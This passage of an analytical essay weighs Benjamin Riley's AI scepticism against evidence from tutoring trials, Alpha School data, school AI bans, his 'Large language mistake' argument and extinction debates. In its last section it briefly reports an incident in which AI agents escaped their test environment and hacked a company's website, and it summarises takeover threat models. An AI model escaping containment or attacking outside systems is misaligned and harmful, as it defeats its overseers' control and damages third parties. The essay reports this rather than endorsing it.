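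The instructors' tools included exam-practice tutors, simulated business meetings and coaches that asked Socratic questions. Most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they saw an answer. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their classes for the success, and contrast it with the poor results of uniform tools imposed from above. They may be right, but they did not test this, because no class in their trial used a uniform tool. They also had too few classes to tell which designs worked. Even so, one university trial found harm and another found a gain, so Lake's question about how to shape the technology is more useful than any single verdict on AI tutors.

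Comparisons with human tutors bear more directly on theory of mind. If a tutor must infer what a student is thinking, people should have a clear advantage over AI. *StudentBench* (2026) tested this with material from the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam. The researchers randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. With little guidance, the AI tutors decided what to teach, planned the lessons, taught by text chat and wrote the practice problems. Students learned as much from the AI tutors as from the human tutors.

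Oreopoulos and Low describe a similar result from five British secondary schools. When a student's wrong answer revealed a misconception, a chat with a tutor opened. Students whose tutor worked from AI-drafted messages did at least as well as those with a human tutor alone. A human expert checked every draft before sending it.

These results count against Riley's claim that LLMs cannot tutor because they lack theory of mind. Either the models now infer enough about a student or good tutoring needs less inference than he supposed. But GRE students are very different from twelve-year-olds in a remedial class. A human tutor can notice when a child has stopped trying and respond, while the chatbot in Tennessee mostly waited for a message.

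### Alpha School

Riley's latest evidence comes from Alpha School, the private school company he has been investigating in his newsletter. On October 23, 2026, Dana Goldstein of The New York Times published test data the company had given her. Alpha's marketing promises "2x" growth, meaning students progress twice as fast as usual. *The future of education isn’t here* (Riley, 2026) quotes her finding that only 42% of students had achieved this in both mathematics and reading. About a fifth of the students had started the year in the lower half nationally in mathematics, and 37% of that group met the target by winter.

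Riley concluded that Alpha fails to double the learning of many of its students even by its own measure. The figures support his conclusion and refute Alpha's advertising, but they don't show that students would have learned more elsewhere. A school where 42% of students grow at twice the usual rate in two subjects could be doing well, or it could be enrolling children who would learn quickly anywhere. Only a comparison group could show which is true. The think tank Third Way's *Optimizing AI's Role in K-12 Education* cites a figure of 2.6 times the usual progress at Alpha, but sensibly cautions that it cannot be generalised.

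The Alpha figures are poor evidence about LLM tutors. Riley presented the story as part of a Silicon Valley project to replace teachers with AI, and the Times headline called Alpha "an A.I. School". But the software he names is TimeBack, which he says students hurry through to earn points they can spend, and Third Way describes Alpha's mornings as "fully personalized computer-based instruction". Neither account mentions a chatbot that discusses a student's work, as Khanmigo does. The figures are more relevant to Riley's older argument against personalised learning, but they fit it awkwardly, because he had warned that children who set their own pace would go too slowly and his complaint about Alpha is that students rush to earn rewards.

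## Riley's place among critics of AI in education and beyond

Riley calls himself an AI sceptic, someone who doubts prominent claims about what AI can do or what good it will bring. Sceptics doubt different claims, and in December 2024 Riley got into a public argument about who the sceptics are.

### Newton's two camps

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, had just published an essay called "The phony comforts of AI skepticism", which sorted critics into two camps. The first, in which Newton included himself, holds that "AI is real and dangerous". Its members expect AI to transform life, for good and ill, and perhaps to lead soon to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person across most mental work. The second holds that "AI is fake and it sucks". Newton thought its members were so focused on AI's current limits that they missed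 its progress, and he blamed Gary Marcus for inspiring them.

Riley replied in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* that nearly everything about this was wrong. He had pressed Newton on the social network Bluesky to name sceptics other than Marcus, and Newton offered only the journalist Ed Zitron and the website Pivot to AI. Riley concluded that Newton had mistaken one branch for the whole movement. He described eight groups of sceptics and gave Marcus a ninth category to himself because Marcus fits into several.

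| Riley's group | What its members argue, in short | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Bigger LLMs alone will not reason and generalise as people do | Melanie Mitchell |
| Neuroscientists and linguists | Fluent language does not prove understanding | Evelina Fedorenko |
| Critics of AI art and literature | Art and writing express something essential to being human | Jane Rosenzweig |
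| Education sceptics | AI is the latest school technology to promise too much | Dan Meyer |
| The "DAIR wing", after a research institute | Powerful companies use AI in ways that harm people with less power | Timnit Gebru |
| "Neo-Luddites" | The industry's business model is bad, and so are its effects on workers | Ed Zitron |
| The "Princeton School" | AI can do harm but will not kill everyone | Arvind Narayanan |
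| Technical sceptics | People should learn how the systems work and where they break | Sean Trott |

Willison (2024), a programmer whom Riley listed among the technical sceptics, wrote that the description sounded right.

For each group, Riley asked whether its members believe AI is fake or sucks. He answered "Kind of" for the neo-Luddites and "No" for the rest. He is convincing about "fake", since nobody would worry about students relying on a tool that did nothing, but less so about "sucks", because several of these groups think AI is already doing serious damage.

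Riley's list also has no group for people who expect AI to become very powerful and dread the result, though Newton's first camp had room for them. The only group he defines by its view of extinction dismisses the danger. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who has warned of catastrophe, appears only in a footnote, where Riley counts him as close to the movement because he admits that current LLMs have limits. Most of the sceptics on the list think either that AI is weaker than its makers say or that the makers are greedier than they say.

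### Teaching, writing and refusal

Riley counts himself among the education sceptics, but he takes most of his arguments from cognitive scientists. Other critics in education draw on how students learn in class and through writing. Dan Meyer, a former mathematics teacher who works in educational technology, argues that a good teacher draws out students' half-formed ideas and gets the class working on them together, which a student typing alone to a chatbot misses. Jane Rosenzweig, of Harvard, says students find out what they think by struggling to write it down, so getting a decent draft from a chatbot defeats the purpose of the assignment.

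Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, goes further than any of them. In *Critical AI*, a collection of resources on her website, olivia.science, she and her colleagues reject the idea that universities must adapt to AI or fall behind. They want universities to take back control of their technology and to protect students and staff from losing skills. Guest also thinks the pursuit of human-like machines comes from circular reasoning and anthropomorphism. Her view is close to that of Riley, who compares minds and machines mainly to show how they differ. The two differ more in their audience, since Guest wants "critical AI literacy" to give people an expert's grasp of the field, whereas Riley writes for people outside it.

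Riley ties his case more closely to what the software can do than Meyer, Rosenzweig or Guest do, so his is the easiest to test and the most vulnerable to improvements in the software. If a chatbot could diagnose every mistake a child made and teach fractions as well as a person, Riley would lose his argument about theory of mind, though he could still worry about effort. Meyer could still object that the class had lost its discussion, and Rosenzweig that the student had not written the essay. Guest's objection would hardly change, because it concerns who controls universities and what happens to the people in them.

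### The Brookings report and the bans

Doubts like these have reached mainstream policy research. In January 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a report on students and AI, which Roytburg (2026) covered for Fortune in *Teachers decry AI as brain-rotting junk food for kids*. The researchers spent a year on what they called a "premortem", an attempt to work out how something might fail while people can still change it. They held hundreds of interviews, ran focus groups, consulted experts and reviewed more than 400 studies. They concluded that the risks of generative AI for students currently overshadow its benefits.

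The researchers' main worry, that students use AI in place of learning, is almost the same as Riley's. They describe students in "passenger mode", who come to school and do the bare minimum. They also worry that the chatbots teenagers use as companions offer a friendship that never requires patience or compromise, which was not the main subject of Riley's guide for educators.

A premortem is designed to identify possible failures, and interviews can't show how many students have stopped thinking. One teacher told the researchers, "Students can't reason," which is evidence only about the classrooms that teacher has seen. Roytburg's account is therefore better evidence that many educators share Riley's fear than that the fear is correct. Brookings recommended using AI to support human judgement, teaching a "holistic AI literacy" close to what Riley means by the term, and regulating the companies.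 It did not tell schools to refuse AI. The researchers also noted that chatbots have become a lifeline for girls in Afghanistan, whom the authorities bar from school.

Some school systems went further. In September 2026 New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI tools for about 600,000 students up to eighth grade, and days later Los Angeles removed generative AI from students' district devices. Jaime Casap, who spent 15 years at Google promoting classroom technology, made the opposing case in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, an October article for the education news site EdSurge. He grants that most classroom technology has not earned anyone's trust, but he wants sceptics to separate the products backed by evidence from those that are not, and he thinks a blanket ban abandons that effort.

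His main example is a reading test in New Mexico. Software from Amira Learning listens to five- and six-year-olds read aloud and picks out where they stumble. It flagged 16.7% of first graders for signs of dyslexia, in line with national estimates. The previous computer test had flagged as many as 45%. Casap says this was often because a child's first language was not English.

The lower figure may not be more accurate, because the new test could be missing children who have dyslexia. Only a full assessment of the same children would show whether it is. The example also has little bearing on the two cities' restrictions, which cover chatbots and similar tools and would not affect Amira's test. Casap acknowledges this but fears that parents and lawmakers will stop distinguishing the test from those tools. In Santa Fe and Albuquerque, parents have already organised against the test, partly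 over privacy. Riley's reasoning would support the distinction, since a child who reads aloud to Amira still does the reading, and a teacher decides what to do about the result.

### From pragmatist to adversary

By the time the bans arrived, Riley had moved a long way from the "pragmatic" position of his founding statement. In July 2024, he wrote in his letter to Robin Lake that dialogue was the best way to advance what people collectively know. He still sounded moderate that December in his reply to Newton: "AI isn't fake. Sometimes it sucks. Sometimes it doesn't." But he added that people who say it doesn't suck held most of the power, and that he would try to balance them out in education. A person with moderate beliefs can decide to argue only one side for that reason.

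Riley sounded less moderate the next spring. In a post from about March 2025, *AI Insider reveals secrets about artificial general intelligence*, he passed on the thoughts of an unnamed insider, then revealed that every word came from a public podcast with Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. He was mocking commentators who cite anonymous sources. The post ended more grimly, claiming that American democracy was crumbling and that AI was central to what linked the country's politics to the future of its schools. In April Riley published what he called a "roll call of those in US education aligning with technofascism".

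Readers may have encouraged Riley. He had almost scrapped an earlier retort to the podcast host Ezra Klein because he wanted to offer a positive vision, but it became his second most popular post. "Clearly, y'all like snark," he wrote. Popularity can't be the whole explanation, since by early July the roll call had 12 likes, while a May post called "AI is Stone Soup" had 134.

On July 1, 2025, Riley published "Adopt the adversarial attitude toward AI", subtitled "It's not cherry picking to focus on the failures of large-language models". He had already shown what such an attitude might look like that May, when he interviewed Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta who devises tasks that make LLMs fail, for *How to outwit generative AI*. Whether this is cherry-picking depends on the claim at issue. One clear failure is enough to refute the claim that a chatbot never gets algebra wrong, but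 a school choosing software needs to know how often a tutor will mislead its pupils, and nobody can work that out from even a hundred hand-picked failures. Riley himself admitted in 2024, writing about Khanmigo, that nobody had those figures.

### The guide's evidence

The 2026 illustrated guide to resisting claims that AI in education is inevitable is also adversarial. It opens with a slide by Rosenzweig and advice to ask AI enthusiasts to clarify their premise, which is sensible whatever one thinks of AI. Cognitive Resonance then likens AI to addictive products that companies once marketed to children until policy and changing norms brought them under control. The comparison supports the case against inevitability, because a society that has restricted one product can restrict another, but it doesn't show that AI is similarly harmful.

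The guide's main research source is a paper on "cognitive surrender". Its researchers ran several studies in which people could consult an AI system while answering questions. They call the AI "System 3", adding it to the two systems psychologists often use to describe human thought, fast intuition and slow deliberation. Participants readily consulted the AI and often adopted its answer. The researchers think fluent, confident replies make people less likely to notice when they should stop and check.

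They distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one step and stays in charge of the rest. In the pen and crayon problem from Riley's test of Khanmigo, a student who sets up the equation and uses a calculator to halve $4.50 is offloading, and would notice if the screen showed 225. If the student instead pastes in the whole problem and copies the reply, that is surrender, and the student would copy a wrong answer too.

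This fits Riley's view that people avoid effortful thinking when they can. But someone who only wants an answer may be reasonable to accept it from a system that is nearly always right. For a student, the harm is failing to learn, and a study of how people answer questions with AI at hand does not measure learning. The Wharton trial in Turkish classrooms did measure it, so that trial remains the better evidence for Riley's case.

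The guide is less careful with a Stanford review, which Cognitive Resonance introduces as proof of "the complete lack of empirical research" in support of AI in education. The reviewers went through more than 800 papers and did find strong causal evidence, though in only 20 of them, and none of the 20 was a high-quality study of students in American schools. They also reported that students did better in mathematics practice, programming and writing while they had AI tools, but that results were mixed once students worked alone. They found more promise in tutors designed to guide students than in general chatbots.

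### The argument of "Large language mistake"

In November 2025 Riley took his case well beyond schools with "Large language mistake", an essay in The Verge. Slashdot's *AI Can't Think* opened a long discussion of it, and according to *The Larger Language Mistake*, a detailed reply, LeCun and the psychologist Alison Gopnik praised the essay and a federal court cited it within days. Its main argument has three steps:

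1. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are, at their core, models of language.
2. In people, thinking is largely independent of language.
3. So better models of language will not add up to thought, and more data and computing power will not turn them into an intelligence that matches or surpasses ours.

For the second step, Riley relied on a 2024 commentary in Nature by Fedorenko, whom he had listed among the sceptics, and two colleagues. Brain imaging shows that when people do mathematics or work out what somebody else has in mind, they use brain networks distinct from the one that handles language. There is also evidence from people who have lost language through brain damage. According to Landymore's summary in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, many of them can still solve mathematical problems, follow nonverbal instructions and understand other people's emotions. They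 could not do these things if thinking required language. Babies explore and experiment before they can talk, which also suggests that thinking does not require language.

That is strong evidence about people. The problem is the third step, because findings about how the human brain divides its work don't limit what a trained network can compute. *The Larger Language Mistake* makes this objection using Fedorenko's paper, in which she and her colleagues write that language "reflects" human thought. A reflection has the structure of the thing it reflects, so language can carry a great deal of information about thought even if the brain handles the two separately.

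Riley's argument relies on two meanings of "language". In the brain research, it means a particular network that handles words and grammar. In "large language model", it means the text the model was trained on, which includes proofs, computer programs and arguments. Predicting such text well can take more than a grasp of words and grammar, so the model isn't limited to what the brain's language network does. A patient who can calculate without words shows that human arithmetic doesn't need language, but this doesn't establish what a different kind of network might learn from large amounts of written arithmetic.

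Riley answered that some knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, never gets into writing. He also argued that intelligence is a vague idea, so the human brain is the best yardstick available, and that artificial neural networks began as attempts to model the brain. The bicycle example is his best point, and it may well explain why a system trained on text would struggle with a physical skill. But it gives little reason to expect such a system to fail at mathematics or programming, which are among the things people have written down most completely. The yardstick argument supports comparing machines with brains, but it falls far short of showing that only something organised like a brain can think.

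Many of Riley's critics hold some version of functionalism, the view that what makes something a thought is what it does, regardless of what carries it out. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio, one of the critics of AI art on Riley's list, finds the same view behind another commentary in Nature, which declared that AGI had already arrived. Salvaggio rejects that conclusion. A critic can fault Riley's third step without accepting that AGI has arrived. If brain scans leave the question open, the obvious approach is to look at what the systems achieve.

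### After the Riemann hypothesis

Riley ended the essay with a second argument, about discovery. Scientists make great leaps, he wrote, when they grow dissatisfied with the ideas they have inherited, and an AI system has no reason to be dissatisfied with its training data. It can remix what people already know, he argued, but it will remain a "dead-metaphor machine". Earlier that year Riley had agreed with LeCun's statement that chatbots "are incapable of inventing new things". Landymore discussed the essay alongside a study by David Cropley, an engineering professor, who calculated that an LLM's creativity could never exceed that of an average person.

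A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November 2026, a year after the essay. Bernhard Riemann had proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers, in 1859, and generations of leading mathematicians had failed to prove it. An average person could not have proved it, and nobody could have copied the proof from existing text, because none existed. The claim that such systems can only recycle what people know was wrong as a forecast about mathematics.

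Riley could defend a narrower claim. In answering his critics, he had reduced his position to the claim, quoted in *The Larger Language Mistake*, that scaling up "linguistic data" will not be enough to produce all-knowing robots. Today's leading systems also learn by reinforcement and use tools, so their success does not strictly refute that. But the claim then has little bearing on the products AI companies sell, and in the essay Riley had said that LLMs would not think "no matter how many data centers we build". He could also point out, correctly, that Riemann asked the question and AI only helped to answer it. A machine that found a new question worth 160 years of work would be even more impressive, but most human scientists spend their careers on questions somebody else asked, and this is not usually taken as evidence that they don't think.

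His literal conclusion, that language models will not become superintelligent, still stands, since a system can prove a famous theorem and be poor at much else. In March, eight months before the proof, Mitchell told Riley (2026) in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* that LLMs did not yet have the models of the world that people use to cope with novelty. She left open whether an intelligent system needs a body. Her position is safer because it concerns what the systems lack at a given date and can change as the systems change.

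### Warnings of extinction

The essay matters for the debate over whether AI could end humanity, which Riley has mostly kept out of. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic, warned that it could, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company's head of alignment quickly agreed. If Riley were right about language models, such warnings would lose much of their urgency, because the systems now in development would never become powerful enough. Some urgency would remain, because LeCun, whom Riley cites with approval, wants to build machines that understand the physical world by other means, and those machines could also be dangerous.

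The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Lawfare, it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. Riley's essay bears on whether anyone will build such a system from a language model, but not on the other questions. Fortune connects the public alarm partly to an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI can cause this kind of harm whether or not it thinks as people do.

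Riley does not appear to have published a direct argument against the extinction warnings. His founding statement dealt only with the fear of a sentient AI. He has come closest since then in the interview with Mitchell, when he mentioned telling a friend that cognitive scientists don't take Yudkowsky seriously. Mitchell agreed that science fiction has primed people to take extreme scenarios too seriously, but said that the disagreement among experts also shows how uncertain things are. Yudkowsky's standing among cognitive scientists is irrelevant to whether his argument is sound, and Riley's remark doesn't address Coxon or Anthropic's head of alignment, whose warnings come from inside the industry.
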